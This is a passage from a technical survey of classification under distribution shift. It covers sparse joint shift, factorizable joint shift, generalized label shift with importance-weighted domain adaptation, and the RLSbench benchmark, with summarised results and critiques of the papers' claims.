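For continuous features, SEES-c writes the weight for each class as a sum of fixed functions with non-negative coefficients. It chooses the coefficients to minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from the target inputs to the reweighted source inputs. A penalty on each feature's coefficients pushes most of them to zero. The paper's formula adds this penalty to a quantity that the method maximizes, which would reward using more features, so the sign is presumably a mistake. The method takes p(y|x) from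 the trained classifier, so errors in the predicted probabilities carry over to the weights.

The choice of functions limits which shifts SEES-c can represent. Chen and colleagues used linear functions for continuous features in their experiments. With non-negative coefficients, such a weight can rise with age but never fall, so it could not describe the younger patients in their cancer example unless the age scale were reversed. The weights also add the effects of separate features, so they could not describe a rise in infections only among older men.

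### How well it worked

In the COVID-19 simulation, the classifier's accuracy fell by 15.5 percentage points from source to target. Chen and colleagues compared SEES with BBSE, which assumes label shift, and with KLIEP and DLU, which assume covariate shift.

| Method | Estimated fall in accuracy (points) | Mean squared error of weights | Correlation with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEES-d | 16.7 | 0.002 | 0.996 |
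| SEES-c | 18.4 | 0.003 | 0.996 |
| BBSE | 26.3 | 0.144 | 0.857 |
| KLIEP | 1.58 | 0.573 | −0.112 |
| DLU | 0.38 | 0.320 | 0.328 |

Any method that uses one weight per class and gives positives the larger weight would get the same correlation as BBSE here. The best such weights, those in the table of age groups, would have a mean squared error of 0.094. BBSE's higher error implies that it estimated positivity at about 76% instead of 65%. KLIEP did worse than no correction, since a weight of 1 for everyone would have had an error of 0.354.

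The result for SEES-d looks partly lucky. Chen and colleagues repeated the simulation 200 times with new samples and describe the variance of every method's estimate as small. But the variance for SEES-d was 0.0033, a standard deviation of 5.7 points, which is more than a third of the fall in accuracy being estimated. The standard deviation was 0.4 points for SEES-c and 1.7 points for BBSE.

Another experiment on the same records compared three kinds of shift. Taking square roots of the errors in the paper converts them to percentage points:

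| Method | Label shift | Covariate shift in age | Joint shift of label and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEES-c | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| SEES-d | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| BBSE | 2.0 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| KLIEP | 6.7 | 2.8 | 13.9 |
| DLU | 5.4 | 1.0 | 15.8 |

Each baseline failed badly on at least one kind of shift it was not designed for, while SEES stayed within five points on all three. SEES did as well as the best baseline under pure label shift, but under pure covariate shift DLU was three to four times as accurate. Chen and colleagues say that SEES matched the best baseline in both cases.

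They also simulated SJS in records of bank customers and credit card clients. With more data, the errors of SEES shrank, while those of BBSE and KLIEP stayed almost the same because sampling error was not their main source of error. SEES became less accurate as more features shifted with the label. In one test, three features shifted and the user set m from 0 to 7. The errors of SEES-d barely changed for m from 2 to 5, although the theorem gives no guarantee when m is half of the features or more. The errors grew when m was further from 3.

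#### Census data

The simulations were designed to satisfy SJS. For a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues used US census data to predict whether people were employed, earned more than $50,000 or had health insurance. They trained a classifier on one state (or one year, for insurance) and estimated its accuracy on another. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

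| Classifier | Task | BBSE | KLIEP | SEES-c | SEES-d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Employment | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Gradient boosting | Income | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Gradient boosting | Insurance | 2.1 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Neural network | Employment | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Neural network | Income | 9.8 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Neural network | Insurance | 10.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
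| Decision tree | Employment | 5.7 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Decision tree | Income | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Decision tree | Insurance | 2.4 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The paper's headline figure, an error reduction of up to 66%, comes from comparing SEES-c with KLIEP on the insurance data with gradient boosting (1.7 against 5.0). In the same setting, SEES-c reduced error by 19% compared with BBSE, while SEES-d did slightly worse than BBSE (2.2 against 2.1). SEES-c had lower error than both baselines in all nine rows, but SEES-d, the version with the theoretical guarantee, had higher error than one of them in three rows.

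These results suggest that SJS described the differences between states and years better than label shift or covariate shift did, but they don't show that SJS held. The table also omits how much accuracy actually changed, so it is unclear how much better SEES did than assuming no change.

### Why a good fit does not identify the shifted features

Tasche objects to how both algorithms choose features. A set of features that fits the target inputs better than another may still be the wrong set, because a flexible enough assumption fits any inputs. Covariate shift, for example, always fits perfectly because it lets the inputs change in any way.

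He also points out that SEES-d scores each set J using the feature combinations that contain J, so the evidence differs from set to set. This does no harm when SJS holds exactly, because the correct set still fits perfectly. But if SJS holds only approximately, the scores of different sets are not comparable, and the method may miss the best one.

Tasche proves that if SJS holds for one set of shifted features, it also holds for every larger set that contains it. For example, if label shift holds within each age group, it also holds within each combination of age and sex. The set of shifted features is therefore never unique, so a method has to prefer small sets to give a useful explanation.

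Tasche suggests using this property to simplify the search. Any m-SJS with m below d is also SJS for some set of d − 1 features, so the search would need to try only sets of that size. There would be fewer candidates, but each would be much harder to fit. With eight yes/no features, a set of seven defines 128 groups, and the remaining feature would have to distinguish the classes in every group.

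### Factorizable joint shift

He, Yang and Wang proposed another way to combine label shift and covariate shift in 2021, called factorizable joint shift. It assumes that the importance weight is a product of one function of the inputs and one function of the label:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = u(x) × v(y)

Label shift is the case where u is constant, and covariate shift the case where v is constant. With two classes, the assumption means that everyone's odds of disease change by the same factor. The assumptions differ in what they allow this factor to be:

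| Assumption | Factor by which the odds of disease change | Do unlabeled data determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 1 | Fixed in advance |
| Label shift | Ratio of target to source prior odds | Yes, if the classifier is informative |
| Factorizable joint shift | Any positive number, the same for everyone | No |
| Sparse joint shift | One number for each group defined by x_I | Yes, if the other features separate the classes well enough |

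An earlier example had a source prevalence of 10% and a classifier that gave 52% of target patients a low score, 20% a middle score and 28% a high score. The estimated target prevalence was 30% under label shift and 15% under covariate shift. Under factorizable joint shift, a factor of 1 gives 15%, 3.9 gives 30%, 9 gives 41% and 36 gives 62%, and all four fit the target scores exactly. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* proves that, with two classes, an exact fit generally exists for every prevalence strictly between 0 and 100%.

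He, Yang and Wang proposed a method for estimating the weights without target labels, but it tended to return covariate shift as its answer. Tasche shows that if the target prevalence is known from another source, such as a survey, one can solve for the factor and correct individual predictions. In *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), Tasche finds that SJS is suitable for estimating prevalence, but that factorizable joint shift is unsuitable without further constraints. Neither assumption is a special case of the other. In the COVID-19 simulation, the odds changed by a factor of 6 for the old and 1.5 for the young, which factorizable joint shift does not allow.

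### Checking SJS without labels

If the shifted features are known, a hospital can run the mixture test of Vaz and colleagues separately in each group and correct for running several tests. Each group has fewer cases than the whole sample, so the test would detect only larger violations.

If the hospital doesn't know which features shifted, it could use the distance that remains after SEES-d chooses its best set as a test statistic. It would have to simulate how large this distance gets by chance when SJS holds. Chen and colleagues did not use the distance this way.

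Tasche describes another check, in which a hospital compares the distribution of the other features, given x_I, in the source and target data. If the distribution is the same and the other features are informative enough, SJS and covariate shift either both hold or both fail. If it differs and no input rules out any class, at most one of them holds. The comparison cannot show that SJS holds. Tasche constructs a target population in which only the distribution of x_I changes among the inputs, but every patient's risk is squared, so a risk of 50% falls to 25%. Both assumptions fail there, but the unlabeled data look the same as they would if both held.

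Unlabeled data also cannot reveal violations of SJS that look like a change in prevalence. In the age-group example, the classifier flagged 49% of the aged and 12.5% of the young. Label shift cannot explain both rates with a single prevalence, so unlabeled data can reject it. SJS in age fits both rates and gives an overall prevalence of 65%. But the flagged rates would be the same if half of each group were infected and a new variant had raised the classifier's sensitivity among the aged from 60% to 93%. The true prevalence would then be 50%.

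Chen and colleagues say their simulation represents a COVID-19 variant that is more harmful to older people. A real variant like that would probably change both how many older people are infected and what symptoms they have. SJS in age would then fail, because it assumes that symptoms stay the same among people of the same age and infection status.

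## Generalized label shift: looking for a representation in which label shift holds

Sparse joint shift suits records with separate columns, such as age, sex and symptoms. It is less useful for images, because a new scanner can alter every pixel. Label shift then fails for the images themselves, but it may still hold for a summary of each image that leaves out the scanner's effects. Generalized label shift (GLS) is the assumption that label shift holds for such a summary.

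The idea comes from domain adaptation, which Kouw and Loog define as predicting labels in target data from labeled source data and unlabeled target data. In a neural network for this task, one part, g, turns an image x into a list of numbers z = g(x), called a learned representation, and a second part, h, predicts the label from z. Developers train both parts, so they can influence which differences between source and target images remain in z.

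### Why matching the whole distribution causes errors

Many methods train g so that z has the same overall distribution in the source and target data. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) does this with a discriminator, a network that learns to predict from z whether an image came from the source or the target data. DANN trains g to make the discriminator fail, while training g and h together to classify the source images. Other methods instead minimize a kernel distance between the source and target representations.

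This causes errors when the class priors differ. Suppose 10% of source patients and 30% of target patients are ill. If z has the same distribution in both, h flags the same share of patients in both. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source data flags 10%, so in the target data it misses at least 20 of the 30 ill patients in every 100. In either dataset, the flagged share can differ from the prevalence by at most the error rate, so the source and target error rates of any classifier built on z must add up to at least 20%, the difference in prevalence.

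Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a lower bound of this kind for two classes. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended it to any number of classes:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (√D_Y − √D_Z)²

D_Y is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the source and target class priors, and D_Z is the same divergence between the source and target distributions of z. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for non-overlapping ones. The bound applies when D_Y is at least as large as D_Z, and it is highest when alignment is perfect. In the example, D_Y is about 0.047, so perfect alignment gives a bound of 2.3%, far below the 20% from direct counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound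 is not the tightest possible.

They also trained a DANN to transfer between three digit datasets with different class proportions. Its accuracy on the target digits rose quickly in the first few iterations and then gradually fell, even though its accuracy on the source digits kept improving.

### The definition, and two representations that always satisfy it

Tachet des Combes and colleagues replaced the requirement that z match overall with a requirement that it match within each class. A representation z = g(x) satisfies GLS if

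q(z|y) = p(z|y) for every class y

If g leaves the image unchanged, this is ordinary label shift. Otherwise the images may differ a great deal between source and target. For example, two collections of handwritten digits may differ in line thickness and resolution, while the outlines look much the same.

Some representation always satisfies GLS. For example, if g returns 0 for every image, then z is 0 in every class, in both source and target data. But a classifier built on this z cannot tell ill people from healthy ones. GLS therefore restricts the data only if we also require z to separate the classes.

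A perfect classifier also satisfies GLS. If every image has one correct label and g returns it, every ill patient has z = 1 and every healthy patient has z = 0, whatever the prevalence. A method that matches the overall distribution of z would reject this g, because z = 1 for 10% of source patients and 30% of target patients. Under GLS, developers can align the two sets of images without giving up accuracy.

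GLS is also enough for estimating prevalence, because under GLS every classifier built on z keeps its sensitivity and false-positive rate. Vaz and colleagues test weak prior shift, which is GLS with the classifier's score as the representation.

### Which conditions a developer can check

Under GLS, each class keeps its source error rate in the target data. The overall target error is a weighted average of these rates, so it cannot exceed the highest one. A classifier that misses 10% of ill patients and flags 20% of healthy ones makes at most 20% errors at any prevalence. Tachet des Combes and colleagues state this as a limit on the sum of the source and target errors, which is at most twice the highest class error rate. (They call this the "balanced error rate", a name that usually refers to the average.)

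They also give a limit for cases where GLS holds only roughly:

|source error − target error| ≤ L × B + 2(k − 1) × Δ

L is the sum of the absolute changes in the class shares, B is the highest class error rate in the source data, and k is the number of classes. Δ is the largest change in the rate at which the classifier mistakes one class for another. When prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, L is 0.4, so the first term for the classifier above is 0.4 × 0.20 = 8 percentage points. If GLS held, the classifier's error rate would be 19% in the source data and 17% in the target data, a difference of only 2 points. With many classes, the second term can make the limit useless. For example, with 65 classes, a change of one percentage point in a single rate makes that term 128 percentage points.

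Measuring Δ requires target labels, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues looked for a substitute that unlabeled data can supply. If GLS holds, the target representations are a reweighted version of the source representations:

q(z) = Σ_y w_y × p(z, y), where w_y = q(y)/p(y)

This is the mixture condition from the test of label shift, applied to z. It is necessary for GLS but not sufficient. They prove that it becomes sufficient if each class occupies its own region of z and that region is the same in the source and target data.

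Another of their theorems allows the classes to overlap. It limits the total variation distance between the source and target distributions of z within any class. When the reweighted source representations match the target ones exactly, the limit is

(largest weight × source error + target error) / smallest target class share

In the example with 10% and 30% prevalence, a source error of 2% and a target error of 5% give a loose limit of (3 × 0.02 + 0.05) / 0.3 = 0.37. The limit also depends on the target error, which is what the developer wants to know. If the match is exact and the source error is zero, GLS holds if and only if the target error is also zero, so assuming GLS amounts to assuming that the classifier works on the target data.

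| Condition | Can a developer check it without target labels? |
|---|---|
| Low error rate in every source class | Yes |
| Each class has its own region of z in the source data | Yes |
| Reweighted source representations match the target ones | With estimated weights, but not with the true ones |
| Each class has the same region of z in the target data | No |
| Error rates stay the same in the target data | No |

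### Weighting the alignment by class

Tachet des Combes and colleagues modified three existing methods so that they align the target representations with the reweighted source representations. Their version of DANN is the importance-weighted domain adversarial network (IWDAN). It starts with a weight of 1 for every class and repeats these steps:

1. Train the discriminator and g on source and target images, counting each source image by the weight of its class. At the same time, train g and h to classify the source images, with every class contributing equally regardless of its size.
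2. Average the classifier's predicted probabilities over the source images of each true class, which gives the matrix C, and over all target images, which gives μ.
3. Find the weights w for which Cw comes closest to μ, requiring every weight to be non-negative and the implied target class shares to add up to 1.
4. Average the new weights with the old ones and return to step 1.

Step 3 is BBSE with two constraints. Suppose the source prevalence is 10% and the classifier again has 90% sensitivity and a 20% false-positive rate. If it flags 41% of target patients, the estimated weights are 3 for ill patients and 0.78 for healthy ones. Averaging these equally with the starting weights of 1 gives 2 and 0.89, so in the next round ill patients make up 20% of the weighted source images that the discriminator sees. If later estimates are the same, that share approaches 30%, and g can then match the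 source and target images without mapping healthy and ill patients to the same representation.

The constraints make the estimates more stable but can hide evidence that label shift doesn't hold. If the classifier flagged only 15% of patients, the unconstrained estimate would again be −7%, which is impossible, but the constrained estimate would be 0%, which could be correct.

The weights are correct if GLS holds and C is invertible. But GLS does not hold at the start of training, when g has not yet learned to remove the differences between source and target images. Finding a good g requires correct weights, which in turn require a good g. Tachet des Combes and colleagues acknowledge that convergence to the true weights is not guaranteed.

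### Results on digits and photographs of objects

The experiments covered 21 tasks from four collections: handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS), VisDA (computer-generated images to real photographs), Office-31 and Office-Home (both pictures of objects from different sources). In each task, the source and target images came from different sets, so p(x|y) changed. With the original class shares, which were similar in source and target, IWDAN was on average 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points more accurate than DANN.

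To make the class shares differ more, they kept only 30% of the source images in the first half of the classes. The table gives the resulting average accuracy on the target images, in percent.

| Collection | Classes | No adaptation | DANN | IWDAN | IWDAN with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| VisDA | 12 | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office-31 | 31 | 75.7 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
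| Office-Home | 65 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

On the two Office collections, DANN was barely better than no adaptation, while IWDAN gained about 6 points. The weighted versions of the other two methods gained between 2 and 6.5 points over their originals. The researchers also added each of IWDAN's two sets of weights separately to DANN on the digits, using the true class shares. Weighting only the discriminator raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while weighting only the classification of source images raised it to 84.5%. Almost all the gain therefore came from correcting the alignment.

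In another experiment they created 100 transfer tasks between MNIST and USPS with varying class shares. IWDAN beat DANN on all 100, by 6.6 points on average, and the gain grew with the difference in class shares, as the lower bound suggests.

The accuracies are probably higher than a user would get in practice. For each run, Tachet des Combes and colleagues reported the highest target accuracy measured after any pass through the data, but a user without target labels cannot tell which pass that is. They reported the highest to be fair to the original methods, whose accuracy tends to fall as training continues. RLSbench, covered next, compares methods of this kind under a common protocol.

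### When alignment matches the wrong classes

Their results for one digit task show how alignment errors and weight errors occur together. The source data were USPS digits, with only 30% of the images of 0 to 4 kept, and the target data were MNIST digits. DANN had too few source threes to match all the target threes, and its classifier labeled 26% of those as fives. It also labeled 18% of the fours as nines and 16% of the ones as eights.

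| Digit | True weight | Weight estimated with DANN | Weight estimated with IWDAN | Correct with DANN | Correct with IWDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.24 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 63% | 88% |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 94% | 82% |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 92% | 94% |

IWDAN's overall accuracy was much higher, at 94.4% compared with 86.7%, but it labeled 11% of the sevens as nines. Its weights put the share of sevens in the target data about a fifth too low and the share of nines about a fifth too high. A user who wanted to know how common each class is would therefore get wrong answers for these two digits, despite the high overall accuracy.

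In the worst case, the classes swap places completely. Suppose the source data form two well-separated clusters, with 10% of patients ill and 90% healthy. The target images come from a new scanner and also form two clusters, an ill one with 30% of the patients and a healthy one with 70%. Because the new images don't overlap with the old ones, a flexible g can move each target cluster onto either source cluster:

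| | Correct match | Swapped match |
|---|---|---|
| Ill target patients (30%) land on | the ill source cluster | the healthy source cluster |
| Healthy target patients (70%) land on | the healthy source cluster | the ill source cluster |
| Source error | 0% | 0% |
| Estimated weights, ill / healthy | 3 / 0.78 | 7 / 0.33 |
| Mismatch after reweighting | None | None |
| Estimated prevalence | 30% | 70% |
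| Target error | 0% | 100% |

Both solutions fit the unlabeled data perfectly, so nothing in that data moves the algorithm away from the swapped one. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if the source error is zero and the reweighted source representations match the target ones, the next estimate of the weights equals the current one. This holds equally for wrong weights, although they present it as a sign of stability.

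The sufficient condition for GLS rules out the swapped solution because it uses the true weights of 3 and 0.78. A hospital that knew from a survey that about 30% of its patients were ill could also rule it out. But if half the target patients were ill, both solutions would give a prevalence of 50%, and the survey would not help.

Zhao and colleagues constructed an example of this kind. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the positives are those above −0.5. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the positives are those below 1.5. A classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive makes no errors. If g adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, both fill the range from 0 to 1. The source positives are then in the upper half and the target positives in the lower half, so any classifier built on z has source and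 target error rates that add up to 100%. The two classes are equally common in both source and target, so the lower bound is zero and reweighting changes nothing.

A complete swap is unlikely if target images already resemble source images of the same class when training starts. Partial errors are more plausible, especially between similar classes such as sevens and nines. If g moved a quarter of the ill target patients onto the healthy source cluster, the fit would still be perfect, but the estimated prevalence would be 22.5% instead of 30%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest using separate versions of g for source and target images to make GLS easier to achieve, but this would also make such errors easier, because identical source and target images could then have different representations.

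Good alignment after training is therefore weak evidence for GLS. With a fixed classifier, a mismatch between the reweighted source data and the target data shows that label shift has failed. Here, g is trained to remove that mismatch, and it can do so even if it matches the wrong classes.

According to Tasche (2026), GLS implies factorizable joint shift if z keeps all the information in x about the label, in both source and target data. Unlabeled data do not determine prevalence under factorizable joint shift, but they do under GLS if g is given and z separates the classes. The choice of g therefore supplies the missing information. When an algorithm learns g from the same unlabeled data, that information must come from elsewhere, such as the network's initialization or constraints on g. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) raises the same concern about identifiability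 when an algorithm learns the representation and the weights together.

Mismatches are more likely when a class occurs in only one of the two datasets. Ren, Guo and Yan (2026) point out in *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* that alignment can then match that class with a shared one. For example, if the target patients include people with a new disease, g may move them onto the cluster of a known disease. Methods that try to set the extra class aside usually assume that it differs more from the shared classes than source and target images of the same shared class differ from each other. Ren and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails across a whole dataset but generally holds among nearby images, so their method compares images locally. It generally did better than earlier methods on image benchmarks, but it also depends on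 an assumption about the target classes that unlabeled data cannot confirm.

### Changing the features of each class

An older approach limits how each class may change instead of looking for a representation that stays the same. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2013) and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) let both p(y) and p(x|y) change. According to Zhao and colleagues, these papers showed how to correct both changes when the change in p(x|y) follows a parametric family, meaning a formula with a few unknown numbers. For instance, a new scanner might shift and rescale the features of each class.

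Even with such a formula, the two classes can sometimes be swapped. Suppose a score follows a normal curve centered at 0 for healthy source patients and at 2 for ill ones, with the same narrow spread. In the target data, 70% of the scores form a curve centered at 0.5 and 30% form one centered at 2.5. If the scanner added 0.5 to everyone's score, prevalence is 30%. But if each class may shift by any amount, the healthy scores could instead have risen by 2.5 and the ill scores fallen by 1.5, which makes prevalence 70%. The hospital needs a reason to rule out large shifts, perhaps from scanning the same test object on both machines.

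*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) avoids this problem with a stricter assumption, that q(x|y)/p(x|y) is the same function of x for every class. This is the invariant density ratio assumption described earlier, under which expectation-maximization still returns the correct prevalence.

Several labeled source datasets can supply some of the missing evidence, because developers can look for features that keep the same distribution within each class across all of them. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) tested this idea on photographs of celebrities, with smiling as the label. The researchers reversed the link between smiling and an open mouth from the last source dataset to the target data. A method that used the stable features to guide the alignment remained accurate despite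 this. A feature that was stable across every source hospital could still change at the next one, so stability across sources supports GLS but doesn't prove it.

### How much drift in the representation matters

Even a well-trained representation satisfies GLS only approximately. *Learning to Test* (2026) studies a test of whether a physical system breaks a stability requirement more often than a set tolerance. The test assumes that representations of stable cases have the same distribution in both datasets, and that representations of unstable cases do too. In the paper's experiments, these distributions shifted slightly even under harmless changes.

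The paper limits the resulting error in the estimated share of unstable cases. If the representations within the classes drift by a distance δ, the error is at most

δ / (distance between the two classes' representations)

This has the same form as the limit e/(s − f) on the bias of the confusion-matrix estimator. If the two classes are 0.8 apart and the drift is 0.04, the estimate is off by at most 5 percentage points. If they are only 0.2 apart, it could be off by 20. Drift toward the other class causes the largest error, and the researchers confirmed the effect by adding known amounts of such drift to a simulated mass on a damped spring. The test still reached the right decision under sizeable drift when the true share was far from the tolerance, but a small drift could change the decision when the share was near it.

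## RLSbench: 560 shifts in which class priors and class-conditionals both change

Results for adaptation methods are hard to compare because researchers simulate changes in class priors differently and some tune their methods on target labels. Garg and colleagues built RLSbench to compare 13 methods under one protocol. They trained more than 30,000 models on 560 combinations of source and target data, which included images, text and tabular records.

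They call the setting relaxed label shift. The class priors may change in any way, but the distribution within each class may move only a limited distance:

D(p(x|y), q(x|y)) ≤ e for every class y

D can be any measure of distance between distributions. If it is the total variation distance, the earlier limit of e/(s − f) on the error in estimated prevalence applies. Garg and colleagues also suggest the Wasserstein-infinity distance, which pairs the source and target cases of a class so that the largest distance within any pair is as small as possible, and takes that largest distance.

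Total variation distance and Wasserstein-infinity distance can disagree, with one large when the other is small. If a scanner brightens every image very slightly, the Wasserstein-infinity distance is small, but the total variation distance is 1 if the change is always detectable. If 1% of images come out black, the total variation distance is about 0.01, but the Wasserstein-infinity distance is large.

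Garg and colleagues admit that small values of e are hard to verify with finite samples. Hardly any two photographs are identical, so a naive comparison gives the maximum total variation distance even between two samples from the same hospital. Garg and colleagues also say that nobody has rigorously described in what sense the usual benchmark datasets satisfy the definition, and they leave that to future work. RLSbench therefore doesn't give a value of e for any of its shifts.

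### Fifty-six pairs of source and target data

The benchmark combines 14 existing datasets into 56 source-target pairs:

| Data | Task | What changes from source to target | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | Tumors in tissue images | Hospitals 1–3 to hospitals 4 and 5 | 3 |
| MIMIC | Readmission to hospital | 2008 to each year from 2009 to 2013 | 6 |
| US census | Income | 2014 to each year from 2015 to 2018 | 4 |
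| FMoW | Satellite images | 2002–13 to 2013–16 and 2016–18 | 3 |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Comments on different articles | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Small photographs of objects | Added fog, frost or blur; newly collected photographs | 10 |
| Four groupings of ImageNet | Broad classes of object | Different subclasses, newly collected photographs, or both | 16 |
| Office-Home, DomainNet | Objects | Photographs to art, clip art or sketches, among others | 8 |
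| VisDA | Objects | Computer-generated images to real photographs | 3 |

The paper's main text describes the census data as covering different states and periods, but in the list of pairs the states are always Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, and only the year changes.

In the ImageNet groupings, each class contains several kinds of object, and in half of these pairs the target images show only kinds that were missing from the source. These groupings are an extreme form of the changing mix of mild and severe cases, like training on one subtype of a disease and deploying on another.

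For 13 of the 14 datasets, one target is a held-out part of the source data. Changing the priors there gives exact label shift, which Garg and colleagues included on purpose as a reference. They tested each pair at five levels of prior shift, one of which was no added shift, with two random draws per level. The 560 shifts therefore break down as follows:

| | Same p(x\|y) | Different p(x\|y) |
|---|---|---|
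| No added change in priors | 26 | 86 |
| Added change in priors | 104 | 344 |

Priors and class-conditionals both change by design in at most 344 of the 560 shifts (61%). Only 15 of the 56 pairs involve a new hospital, a later year or a new set of articles, the kinds of change a deployed classifier would encounter.

### Drawing the target priors

The original datasets had little or no shift in class priors, so Garg and colleagues created a shift by resampling the target cases. They did not change the source priors, reasoning that developers can choose their training data but not the population they deploy on.

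RLSbench drew the new target priors from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. The parameter for each class was α times that class's original target share, so the new shares average out to the original ones. A smaller α spreads them more widely. If a class's original share is r, the standard deviation of its new share is √(r(1 − r)/(α + 1)).

| α | Standard deviation for a class with a 50% share | Standard deviation for a class with a 10% share |
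|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 points | 9 points |
| 3 | 25 points | 15 points |
| 1 | 35 points | 21 points |
| 0.5 | 41 points | 24 points |

At the most severe level, α = 0.5, 62% of draws with two equally common classes leave one class with less than a tenth of the cases. With any number of classes, two random target cases belong to the same class at least 67% of the time on average. A rule that always named the most common target class would therefore be right at least 67% of the time on average. On DomainNet, the unadapted classifier averaged only 50.5% over all levels of shift. At the severe levels, knowing the target priors can help more than having a better classifier.

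### What happened to the adaptation methods

The methods fall into three families. Domain alignment methods, such as DANN from the previous section and its variant CDANN, make source and target representations similar. Self-training methods label the target cases with the classifier's predictions (pseudo-labels) and train on them. FixMatch, for example, takes a confident prediction on a lightly altered image and trains the network to repeat it on a heavily altered copy. Test-time methods adjust a few parts of a trained network. One such method, BN-adapt, uses the target images to recompute the means and variances that standardize the network's internal features.

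With little or no change in the priors, these methods often beat the unadapted classifier. At α = 0.5, almost all of them did worse than it on the image datasets. The exception was Noisy Student, a self-training method that fixes its pseudo-labels and then trains a new network from scratch. Earlier work had shown that alignment methods such as DANN do worse when the priors shift, and Garg and colleagues found the same problem across all three families.

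BN-adapt can cause this without any alignment. If nearly all target images belong to one class, the new average is close to that class's average features, so standardizing by it removes much of what distinguished the class from the others.

### Balancing the classes, then restoring the priors

Garg and colleagues combined two known corrections that work with almost any of these methods:

1. Resample the source data so that all classes are equally common.
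2. Before each pass of training, predict labels for the target cases and resample them so that all predicted classes are equally common. Then run the adaptation method on the balanced data.
3. After training, estimate the target priors from the classifier's predictions, using a method that assumes label shift.
4. Multiply each predicted probability by the estimated prior of its class, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

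If the trained classifier gives a patient a 60% chance of being ill and the estimated prevalence is 30%, the corrected chance is (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 39%.

Balancing by predicted labels works only as well as the predictions. If 30% of target patients are ill and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%, then 66% of the patients it flags are ill, as are 5% of the others. Giving the two groups equal weight raises the ill share to 35.5%, short of the intended 50%. With a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, it would reach 46%.

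For step 3, RLSbench mostly used RLLS, a variant of BBSE that keeps the importance weights positive and penalizes weights far from 1. It reports that the full correction often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy under large prior shifts, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when the priors stayed the same. The gains in the next table are smaller because it averages over all levels of shift. Each cell gives accuracy in percent before and after correction. The unadapted classifier received only the reweighting in steps 3 and 4.

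| Method | 11 image datasets | Comments | Census income | MIMIC readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 68.9 → 69.0 | 86.8 → 89.1 | 77.4 → 80.0 | 57.6 → 59.0 |
| DANN | 70.9 → 71.8 | 86.6 → 88.8 | 77.2 → 79.4 | 56.4 → 59.2 |
| CDANN | 71.4 → 72.3 | 86.9 → 88.9 | 78.1 → 80.4 | 56.7 → 59.9 |
| Pseudo-labels | not tested | 87.4 → 88.6 | 78.3 → 80.8 | 57.4 → 57.9 |
| BN-adapt | 69.7 → 70.9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
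| FixMatch | 73.4 → 74.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

On images, adaptation mattered more than reweighting. FixMatch with the correction was 5 points better than the unadapted classifier with reweighting. On text and tabular data, reweighting mattered more. It improved the unadapted classifier by 1.4 to 2.6 points, and adaptation added at most about one more point. The text result comes from one dataset and the tabular results from two.

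The averages also don't show how much results differed between image datasets. On Camelyon, the correction raised TENT, a test-time method that builds on BN-adapt, from 82.5% to 88.9%. On the satellite images, it lowered CDANN from 60.8% to 55.2%, and the unadapted classifier with reweighting did best, at 70.3%. The paper's comment that the corrections "seem to help for all datasets" therefore overstates their benefit.

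### Methods designed for this setting

RLSbench included three methods designed for changes in both priors and class-conditionals: the importance-weighted versions of DANN and CDANN from the previous section, and SENTRY, a self-training method that already balances the target data by pseudo-label. All three often performed worse than the unadapted classifier under severe prior shift, and ordinary methods with the two-step correction often beat them.

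Averaged over the image datasets, weighting changed DANN's accuracy from 70.9% to 70.8% and CDANN's from 71.4% to 71.5%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues had reported gains of several points from the same idea. Garg and colleagues suggest that weights have little effect on large networks trained for a long time, presumably because a network that fits every training image has few errors left to reweight. That may be only part of the reason, since most of the gain in the digit experiments came from weighting the discriminator. The designs also differed, in that the earlier experiments subsampled source classes and reported the highest accuracy reached on the target data, whereas RLSbench changed the target priors and used only source data to choose when to stop training.

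When Garg and colleagues used target labels to choose the stopping point, accuracy rose by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data. The tabular increase is larger than any gain from the correction in the tabular columns above.

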